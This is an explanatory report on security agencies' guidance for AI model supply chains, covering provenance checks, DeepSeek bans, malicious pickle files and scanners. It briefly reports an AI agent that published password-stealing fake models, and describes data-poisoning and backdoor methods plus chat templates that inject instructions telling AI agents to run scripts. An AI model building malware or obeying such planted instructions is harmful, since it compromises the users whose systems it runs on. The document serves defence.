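# Security agencies' guidance on AI model supply chains and provenance

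## What the agencies have published and whom it addresses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine its outputs. The developer may or may not also have published the training data and code. Between April 2024 and March 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in seven other countries issued three guidance documents relevant to what an organisation should do before running such a model, or any other AI system that someone else built.

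Suppose a government agency wants a language model to summarise internal documents without those documents leaving its own servers. A member of staff downloads a suitable model from a public sharing platform such as Hugging Face. The download is a folder containing the weights, some configuration files and perhaps some code. The model may well be a derivative model, made by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), merging or compressing another model, or by training on another model's outputs. The files are the product of a model supply chain, which is all the data, models, software, hardware and services that go into an AI system.

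Staff can easily check a file's integrity by computing its hash, a short value that in practice changes if the file changes, and comparing it with the value the publisher lists. A match shows that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash. A digital signature adds cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved the file. Provenance is the record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it along the way. Neither a hash nor a signature provides this record, and the hash will still match if someone tampered with the model before it was published. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of a model's components such as its base model, data sources and software, can hold part of the provenance record if someone filled it in honestly.

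The download exposes the agency to three separate dangers, and a defence against one of them does little against the others.

One risk is that a model file can carry malicious code. To store or share a model, developers pack it into a file that others can load, a step called serialisation. Pickle, a Python file format, can run code when someone loads a file, so an attacker who slips code into a pickle file can run it on the agency's machine before anyone uses the model. The safetensors format avoids this because it holds weights and descriptive data but no executable code.

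A model's weights can also carry unwanted behaviour. One cause is data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The worst kind is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A backdoored model otherwise answers normally, and it need not contain any malicious code for a scanner to find. Converting it from pickle to safetensors does not remove the backdoor.

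Finally, the origin may be unknown or forbidden. Even if scanning and testing find no problems with a model's file or weights, the agency can still have no right to use it. The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, for instance, bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

### The three documents

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) with six other agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their stated goals are to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, to make sure organisations deal with known vulnerabilities, and to offer methods for preventing, detecting and responding to attacks.

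The document is intended for organisations that deploy and operate externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high and the system valuable. It excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The agency in the example is therefore covered if it runs the downloaded weights on its own servers. If its staff use the same model through a commercial chat service, the document does not apply, and the agency depends on whatever checking the provider did.

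A fair part of the 2024 advice is about preventing the theft of model weights, which is mostly not a concern for an agency that imports weights anyone can download. NSA and its partners recommend keeping weights in protected vaults, allowing access only by two people together, and designing interfaces that reveal as little as possible. Theft becomes a concern again if the importing agency fine-tunes the model on sensitive records, since an attacker may be able to extract some of that material from the new weights. Access controls also still guard against tampering. The part on validating a system before and during use is more useful to an importer. It starts from the premise that "models are software" and can have the same kinds of flaws.

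The NSA's *AI Data Security* followed in May 2025. It builds on the earlier document but shifts the focus from the deployed system to the data used to train and operate it. The same agencies wrote it, except Canada's, which leaves six. It names its audience more exactly than the earlier document: the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military), owners of national security systems, civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It lists ten general practices, including encryption, access control and secure deletion, and then discusses three risks at length: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system meets in use gradually stops resembling the data it learned from.

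This advice is partly relevant even to an agency that downloads finished weights and never handles the training data. NSA and its partners point out that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any further models built on those, so anyone who imports a derivative model is exposed to this risk. The document therefore includes a short passage on foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) and the assurances a developer should be able to give about its data.

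The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, first published the most recent document, which covers AI supply chains, on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre distributes, contains the revised text but still has a 2025 copyright line, so it is easy to misdate. Seven foreign partners co-sealed the revision, or put their names to it: the Canadian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity centres, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the NSA. CISA and the FBI, which co-wrote both earlier documents, are not among them.

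Its audience is the widest of the three. It is for organisations and staff that deploy or develop AI systems, whether they outsource nearly everything or build in-house, and the Australian centre labels it as suitable for government, large organisations and infrastructure. The guidance divides the supply chain into five components:

- AI data
- machine learning models
- AI software, such as development frameworks and libraries
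- AI infrastructure and hardware, including specialised chips with their drivers and firmware
- third-party services, from data hosting to the management of a whole AI system

For each component, the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists risks, key questions for the organisation to ask itself or its vendor, and mitigations. Under models, it separates malicious code added during serialisation from "model poisoning", its term for malicious changes to the model itself, including backdoors. It also describes a hybrid case, in which an attacker hides pieces of malware among the weights or metadata to be reassembled later.

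The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of what changed in March, lists four new sections. In one, the centre asks organisations to assess the integrity of their supply chain, considering sensitive data, who owns and controls a supplier, and new attack techniques. In another, it asks them to revise their risk management through threat modelling, vulnerability mapping and an incident response plan. The other two cover quarantining and testing outside data before use, and testing model performance. The revision also improved the explanations of trusted sources, model explainability, monitoring and security tools.

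The new quarantine section is under data, and the chapter on models has no equivalent. Having staff inspect an imported model in an isolated system before anyone approves it is at least as sensible as quarantining data, and the 2024 document already recommends something similar. The three documents overlap, but the latest does not replace the others, so an agency that reads only the latest could miss this recommendation.

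### Advice, and what could make it binding

None of the three documents is binding. NSA and its partners "advise", and warn that the practices they recommend may not suit every environment. The Australian centre leaves each organisation to set priorities based on its own risk assessment. The version from NCSC-NZ ends with a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice, and that neither the Australian government nor the co-sealing agencies accept liability for reliance on it. Even the sentences that use the word "require" only suggest what an organisation might require of its suppliers.

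Contracts are the most direct way the advice can become binding. The 2024 guidance suggests considering security requirements when drafting contracts for AI products, and having the main developer supply a threat model, which describes how an attacker might target the system. The 2026 guidance adds audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on a vendor's use of customer data. These measures all assume there is a vendor, but someone who downloads open weights usually has only a licence, which sets out what the user may do and seldom promises anything about security. An agency could instead pay a contractor to supply and host the model, and hold the contractor to the contract's security terms.

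Procurement rules can put the same obligation into all contracts of a certain kind. In the United States, the main attempt to do this for AI security is Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover supply chain risks such as data poisoning, adversarial tampering, theft, insider threats and monitoring. As far as feasible, it should build on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses whether defence contractors meet cybersecurity requirements. The Secretary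 must then amend the department's procurement regulation, known as DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to apply the framework's practices.

How far this would help with an open-weight model depends on who runs it. The definition of the technology expressly includes model weights, but the contractual duties apply to entities that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. They would seem to cover a contractor that hosts a downloaded model for the military, but would not cover a developer who only posted the weights online and has no such agreement. If the department's own staff download and run the model, the framework might still apply to them as internal policy, although it is debatable whether a free download counts as a system the department has "acquired".

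The department does not appear to have published the framework or the DFARS amendment yet. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for either. The section only required a status update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026. Regulations of this sort can be slow, and *FY 2026 NDAA*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions two to four years or longer for some provisions to take effect. The same statute orders the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits. Basumallik and colleagues suspect the department will lean towards speed, because a January 2026 strategy memo put speed first.

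Meanwhile CMMC, the programme that the framework is meant to extend, is under review. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, was due to begin on 10 November. Under a procurement memo from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the defence department, buyers may still ask contractors to assess themselves at the first two CMMC levels, and contractors must still meet NIST's baseline rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that in September officials were working through industry comments meant to inform the reform. The baseline rules apply to a contractor's computers whether or not there is a model on them, and are no substitute for examining the model.

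Section 1533 of the same act also gives the defence department until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means having at least 500 users a year, so a model downloaded by a small team could fall below the threshold. For civilian agencies, Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports a proposed rule on AI and information technology purchases from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying.

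Congress may add more in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee lists a request for a briefing on the department's use of open-weight models among the House proposals. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted the text of a proposed amendment that would call for a description of an AI system's dependencies, down to the components of its components, which is close to a compulsory AIBOM.

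Until such rules arrive, an agency importing a model has to assemble its own procedure from the advisory documents. They divide the work unevenly:

| Task | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) | *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | *Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish origin | Source review, signatures and hashes | Developer assurances about training data | Trusted sources, AIBOMs, signatures and hashes |
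| Check files | Scans for malicious code | Integrity checks for datasets, no advice on model file formats | Safer file formats, model scanners |
| Test behaviour | Adversarial tests, full evaluation after updates | Model testing in general terms | Initial and periodic performance tests |
| Contain | Isolated inspection, sandboxing, access limits, monitoring | Access limits and secure processing of data | Data quarantine, least privilege for software, monitoring |

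## Establishing where a model comes from and whether it may be used

Before opening a downloaded model's files, an agency's staff can find out who published it, what the developer has disclosed about the training data, and whether the law lets the agency run it. It makes sense to check for a legal ban first, because a ban ends the process early. But whether a ban applies can depend on the model's history, which is often hard to establish.

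### What developers disclose

The 2024 guidance advises organisations to review their suppliers and, for models that others trained, to examine the list of data sources if there is one. In 2025 NSA and its partners went further, saying that the developer of a foundation model should be able to give assurances about its data and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. They advised customers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate of this, and to be cautious about any model without such assurances. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre puts more weight on documentation. It recommends choosing models with an AIBOM, or something equivalent, that lists the training data sources and the model's known limitations.

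The certificate would give an agency less assurance than it appears to, because it covers only *known* compromised data, and a developer who never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. An agency would learn much more from evidence that the developer's filtering works, such as test results. NSA and its partners say that developers should ideally supply such evidence along with a description of their filtering, and that customers should review these claims before accepting a model. They concede that filtering malicious material out of web-scale data is still an open research problem, and they decline to prescribe a method.

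Developers may publish much less than this. Meta's July 2024 model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model) for Llama 3.1 says the model was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from publicly available sources, and that the fine-tuning data includes more than 25 million synthetic examples. It does not list the websites or datasets, or certify anything about tampering. If an agency copied all of this into an AIBOM, the entry for data sources would still be nearly empty.

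Some developers disclose far more. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training data for its OLMo models along with the weights and code, so anyone can search the data for a suspicious website or phrase, which is impossible with Llama. Publication does not show that the data is clean, because nobody can read trillions of tokens.

Derivative models make the problem worse. NSA and its partners advise tracking the training data across a model's whole lineage. For a fine-tuned version of Llama, the agency would need an account from every developer in the chain, because neither Meta nor the developer who fine-tuned it can vouch for the other's data.

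### How cheaply someone can poison web data

The 2025 guidance emphasizes data because an outsider can tamper with data without breaking into the developer's systems. The guidance describes two ways to do this.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits the fact that some large image datasets are lists of links. The curator looks at the linked images and publishes the list. Some of the web domains later expire, and whoever buys one controls what people who download the dataset afterward receive from its links. According to NSA and its partners, an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000. For one dataset, COYO-700M, the price could be as low as $60.

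Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its contents twice a month, at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before the snapshot gets the false text into the published copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. According to an analysis that the NSA and its partners cite, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

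Both attacks come from a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The researchers showed that split-view poisoning was possible. They found expired domains in ten popular datasets, bought some, and received requests from people downloading the data. They did not send anyone poisoned images. The $60 was the price of controlling about 0.01% of a dataset, which earlier experiments suggested could be enough to plant a backdoor in some image models. They estimated the Wikipedia figure from the timing of the snapshots and how quickly volunteers undo bad edits, and did not try the attack on the live site.

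There is good evidence that poisoning is cheap and feasible, but much less evidence that it has affected any particular open-weight model. The Australian centre goes further than the 2023 research and says that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it does not name a model, dataset or victim.

The defences are mostly simple, but the people who collect the data and train on it have to apply them. Curators can publish a hash of every item when they add it to the list, and developers can discard anything that no longer matches. Wikipedia could randomise the order in which it copies pages, or hold back edits until someone has reviewed them. An agency that imports finished weights can only ask whether the developer checked hashes when downloading web data, and whether it used snapshots that a trusted party had verified. If the developer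 cannot answer, the agency should assume that nobody checked.

### What hashes, signatures and records prove

The guidance documents recommend several kinds of evidence about origin, and it is easy to expect too much of each.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one the publisher hashed | Who the publisher is, and what happened before publication |
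| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved this exact file | Whether the key holder is honest, examined the model, or still controls the key |
| Provenance record or AIBOM | What the record's author says went into the model | Anything the author left out, got wrong or never knew |
| Developer's certificate | The developer knows of no compromised data | Compromised data that nobody has found |

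A hash is weakest when it is published on the same page as the model file, because an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace both. A signature makes this harder because the attacker also needs the signing key, but it still does not show that the original release was uncompromised.

Signing has long been awkward because publishers had to guard their keys for years and users had to work out which key was the right one. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, ties each signature to an account that the signer logs in with, such as a work email address, and records the signature in a public log. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that can use Sigstore to sign a model's whole folder at once, including the configuration files. Nvidia had begun signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue a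 month earlier. Staff cannot use signatures to check a model that its publisher did not sign. They also need to know which identity to expect, since an impostor can sign a fake Llama under the impostor's own name.

Provenance records could in principle show what happened to a model before publication. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only log of changes to training data, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says such lineage tracking is still under development. It also suggests reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components with instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums.

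Reproducing a large language model by repeating its training is mostly impractical, because few agencies could afford it and two runs on the same data seldom produce identical weights. But an agency can easily repeat smaller steps. If staff need a compressed version of a well-known model, they can download the original and compress it themselves instead of trusting a stranger's compressed copy, which removes one unknown party from the supply chain.

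The Australian centre recommends entering a model version in a registry of verified and tested models once staff have approved it, and repeating the checks before anyone uses a newer version.

### The order against DeepSeek

A well-documented model may still be banned. On 20 October 2026 the Federal Register published an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that bars civilian federal agencies from using the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also reports the order's release. Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has an interagency council review a supplier and make a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the defence department for defence agencies, and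 the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order's terms. Agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must either remove the companies' products from their systems or seek an exception. The removal duty extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems and systems that handle compartmented intelligence are exempt. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

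An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function. CISA decides whether to grant it. The order is dated 24 July, but the notice does not specify when the 60 days began. If they began on that date, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, according to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but one that is only now considering a model with some link to DeepSeek may be too late to apply.

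Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service and app. The company's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to them, and users' prompts could carry sensitive data there. Those worries largely disappear if the agency runs the weights on its own servers with no outside connection. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but according to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research the order cites for that sentence is about DeepSeek's iPhone app, and the order never uses the word "weights". I would not read much into that omission, because the order bans DeepSeek's products in general terms, and an agency that treated downloaded DeepSeek weights as exempt would be taking a considerable legal risk.

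The defence department has a separate ban in its authorization act for fiscal 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, also mentions a December 2025 law aimed at DeepSeek on the intelligence community's national security systems. ETO AGORA summarises a provision on that subject which is narrower than the DHS order. It covers the DeepSeek application and "any successor application or service", with exceptions for national security and research.

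If the agency gets its model through a contractor, the General Services Administration's (GSA) new AI clause may matter too. The GSA issued it at the end of September 2026, ahead of the formal rule. Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are published. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this exception does not cover models with only their weights published.

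### A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs

Suppose the agency prefers a version of Meta's Llama that someone fine-tuned on text generated by a DeepSeek model. Whether the DHS order covers this version depends first on who fine-tuned it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of Llama that it had fine-tuned on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. Although the starting weights came from an American company, these models are DeepSeek products, so a civilian agency has to keep them off its systems.

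It is much harder to say whether the model is banned if an American university did the same work. The university's model contains no DeepSeek weights and sends nothing to China. A ban would depend on the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which, according to The Stochastic Parrot, the order does not define. On a broad reading, the phrase covers the university's model, because the university had to run a DeepSeek model or pay for access to one to produce the training text. On a narrow reading, it covers only products that contain a DeepSeek model. The narrow reading fits DHS's stated worry about data reaching China, but the broad one fits the wording better, since the order refers to what developers used rather than what the product contains.

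Under the broad reading, the order would cover even a model that nobody involved thought of as Chinese, if its developer had trained it on a public dataset without realising that DeepSeek generated part of the data. The agency could not easily find this out, because the hash and the signature would both be valid, and an AIBOM would mention DeepSeek only if its author knew and chose to disclose it.

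For now, a cautious civilian agency would treat the university's model as covered unless its lawyers or CISA say otherwise in writing, and would choose a comparable model instead if one exists. An intelligence agency under the narrower wording would have more freedom to use it, since a fine-tuned Llama is hard to describe as a successor to the DeepSeek application.

### Excluding by origin or judging by tests

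Some members of Congress want restrictions that go well beyond DeepSeek. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praises the order and promotes the No Adversarial AI Act, which he says would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. The bill, introduced in June 2025, applies to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and allows narrow exceptions, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

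In November 2026 Moolenaar and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

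The chairmen's main precedent is Huawei. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also argue that a model reflects the priorities and assumptions of its developers, and that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They found that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If that is right, an agency cannot rely on ordinary testing alone to decide whether to trust a Chinese model.

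Other parts of their case are less relevant to an agency importing a model. They cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek off government servers would not have stopped the attacker, because anyone can download the weights.

The investigation also drew on a joint advisory about distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which NSA, the FBI and CISA released on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop quotes them as saying that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based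 AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique.

This charge concerns how the companies acquired their models' abilities and is not evidence that the weights contain a backdoor. It also complicates the idea of a model's nationality, because if a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs is partly Chinese, then by the same reasoning these Chinese models are partly American if they were trained on the outputs of American models.

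Nvidia proposed a different principle to the GSA during the summer's consultation on the AI clause. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, as Will reports. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this principle because it sells chips to people who run models from any country. The final clause partly reflects Nvidia's position. Contractors now have to pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the government reserves the right to test a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety. But the clause keeps its foreign-control requirements.

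Nvidia's principle works well against the danger DHS stresses most, because an agency's data stays on an isolated server no matter who wrote the model running there. The principle does not address weights that someone has trained to misbehave, since a backdoor can corrupt a summary without sending data anywhere. The chairmen have the better argument about backdoors, at least as long as tests can miss them.

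Their argument also applies to models from friendly countries. Buying an expired domain to plant poisoned data costs the same whether the developer who later trains on it is in Hangzhou or California. Excluding Chinese models protects against developers whom the Chinese government could compel to tamper with their weights, but not against poisoning by outsiders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is more moderate. It lists ownership as one consideration among several and advises treating everything from the web as untrusted. An agency not covered by a ban could reasonably do the same, testing models of doubtful origin more thoroughly and giving them less sensitive work.

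## Checking model files for malicious code

After choosing a model it may lawfully use, the agency has to open the model's files, and some types of file can run malicious code that gives an attacker control of the computer. Such code is easier to guard against than a backdoor in the weights, because staff can refuse most files that can contain it.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects, mostly large named arrays of numbers. When a developer saves the model with pickle, Python writes a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. When someone loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order.

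One of the permitted instructions is to call a function, and the file specifies both the function and its inputs. Ordinary files need this, for instance to turn bytes back into an array. But pickle itself does not limit which functions a file can specify, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the operating system. ReversingLabs, a security company, points out that Python does not check the whole file before it starts running the instructions, so malicious code may already have run by the time staff see an error saying the file failed to load.

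Pickle is still common because PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, has long used it to save them. PyTorch versions 2.6 and later load only weights by default and refuse other function calls, but many servers run older versions, and users can turn this protection off.

A safetensors file contains no code to run. It begins with a table that gives each array's name, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest is numbers. The loading software uses these positions to copy the numbers into memory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the software also rejects any file that the listed arrays do not fill exactly, so an attacker cannot add a program to the end. NCSC-NZ's 2026 guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, recommends weight-only formats wherever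 possible and says they "rarely have significant downsides".

### What JFrog found in 2024

The best-known evidence that people upload harmful pickle files is JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from February 2024. JFrog sells software security tools, including one that blocks malicious models. Its researchers built a system that scanned every new model on Hugging Face several times a day, focusing on the formats most able to run code. After excluding false alarms, they counted about 100 models with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary on deeplearning.ai, 95% of the flagged models were in PyTorch format, and about 20% opened a connection that an outsider could use to control the machine.

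JFrog's main example was a PyTorch model called baller423/goober2, uploaded by a new user. Loading it opened a connection to an address in South Korea. A researcher wouldn't need to do that to show that a model file can run code, and most test uploads do something harmless, such as opening the calculator.

The attacker may still have been a researcher. The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, and a near-identical model from another account, called baller13, came with a warning not to download it. JFrog also let a decoy machine containing fake passwords connect to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command before the connection dropped a day later. The best evidence of harm is that several users reported a dangerous payload in another model from the second account. Hugging Face then blocked the model, and JFrog took the users to be victims.

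JFrog judged that most "malicious" uploads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to show that they could run code. It is unclear how many of the 100 were such attempts.

The count is also hard to interpret because JFrog did not say how many models it had scanned or how often users had downloaded the harmful ones. At around the same time, Protect AI, a competitor, had scanned over 400,000 Hugging Face models. If JFrog scanned about as many, roughly one in 4,000 was harmful. JFrog's findings show that people were uploading working malware, but a user's risk depends on downloads, so they give little indication of how likely a typical user was to encounter it.

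Other counts from the time are much larger because they measure something else. Protect AI found 3,354 models that used functions capable of running arbitrary code, though many of the models may have had an innocent reason to use them. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that all 3,354 "had malicious code".

### Demonstrations and attacks since 2025

Some of the later discoveries also look like tests. In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two PyTorch models that opened a remote connection when loaded and that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked unsafe. The company thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than an attack on real users. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply chain compromises, also records this response.

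The files described in *From .pth to p0wned*, a post by another security company, Rapid7, updated in July 2026, look more hostile. When loaded, they fetched a remote-access program that reported to a control server. Rapid7 does not report any victims, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files.

In November 2026 JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first machine they stole from was the agent's own. Hugging Face showed no warning for one of the fakes, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories (model folders) the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

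The best evidence of real victims comes from a campaign that the company Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026. Antipov (2026) reported it for a Russian security news site in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Someone used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at once and stop about six minutes later. After Hugging Face deleted the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

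The number of victims is probably far below the number of downloads. Automated systems download models repeatedly, and people download files they never run. Attackers can also inflate download counts. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's trending list with over 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake carried a script that stole data from Windows machines. An earlier version of HiddenLayer's post called the download count "likely artificially inflated".

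The most complete recent search covered a narrower kind of attack. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on one's own computer. The five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Düzgün calls these downloads "victims" in the post's title but acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. This rate is reassuring about GGUF files, but it does not apply to the whole platform, because the Pluto Security and JFrog cases involved other kinds of file.

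### What a safe format leaves open

In the two 2026 campaigns with the most downloads, the malware was in scripts that came with the model. Insisting on safetensors would not have protected an agency that ran those scripts. Some models legitimately need their own Python code because their design is too new for the standard software. To run that code, the user has to turn on an option called `trust_remote_code`, which lets the publisher's code do anything the user can. The attacker in the Pluto Security case relied on this option, and the malware ran before any weights loaded.

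A less obvious risk is the chat template, a small program stored with the model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Safetensors models usually have one too, in a separate file. In three of Düzgün's five cases, the template secretly added instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script. In the other two, it made the model start its answers with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack a Windows trojan hidden in the model file. The weights were unchanged in all five, and the model otherwise answered normally.

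The software that loads a model can also have flaws, as can the dozens of libraries a model server depends on. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a flaw in Keras, another program for building models, that let a crafted file run code despite the program's protections. NCSC-NZ's document describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, which even a perfect check of the model would not have prevented.

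Finally, a safetensors file may have been converted from a pickle file. Hugging Face offers a service that does this conversion, and HiddenLayer's researchers found that an attacker could hijack it. According to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, the attacker could then tamper with any model sent for conversion and propose malicious changes to any repository on the platform. This was a demonstration, with no reported victims. The converted file would still be unable to run code, but the attacker might have changed its weights.

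### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository and warns users about files it considers unsafe. It has added scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and since October 2025 it has shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware.

The companies disagree about what a scanner should flag. Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its apparent purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. JFrog argued in March 2025 that too many warnings teach users to ignore them. It examined every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was promoting a competing scanner, so the exact figure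 deserves some caution, but the problem is real. One legitimate model with three million downloads a month was flagged as suspicious.

Scanners also miss malicious models. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* reports JFrog's claim, based on its own evaluation, that it had found 25 malicious models no other scanner on the platform had identified. A year and a half later, JFrog's and Protect AI's scanners both missed the fake Qwen2 models. NCSC-NZ's document warns that the effectiveness of such tools "can be hard to verify".

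Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. On a hypothetical platform with 500,000 models, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 malicious models and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,999 | 5,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 494,901 | 494,906 |
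| Total | 100 | 499,900 | 500,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged models are malicious, which is close to what JFrog reported for pickle scanning. At this rate, a platform has to investigate about 5,000 harmless models to find 95 malicious ones.

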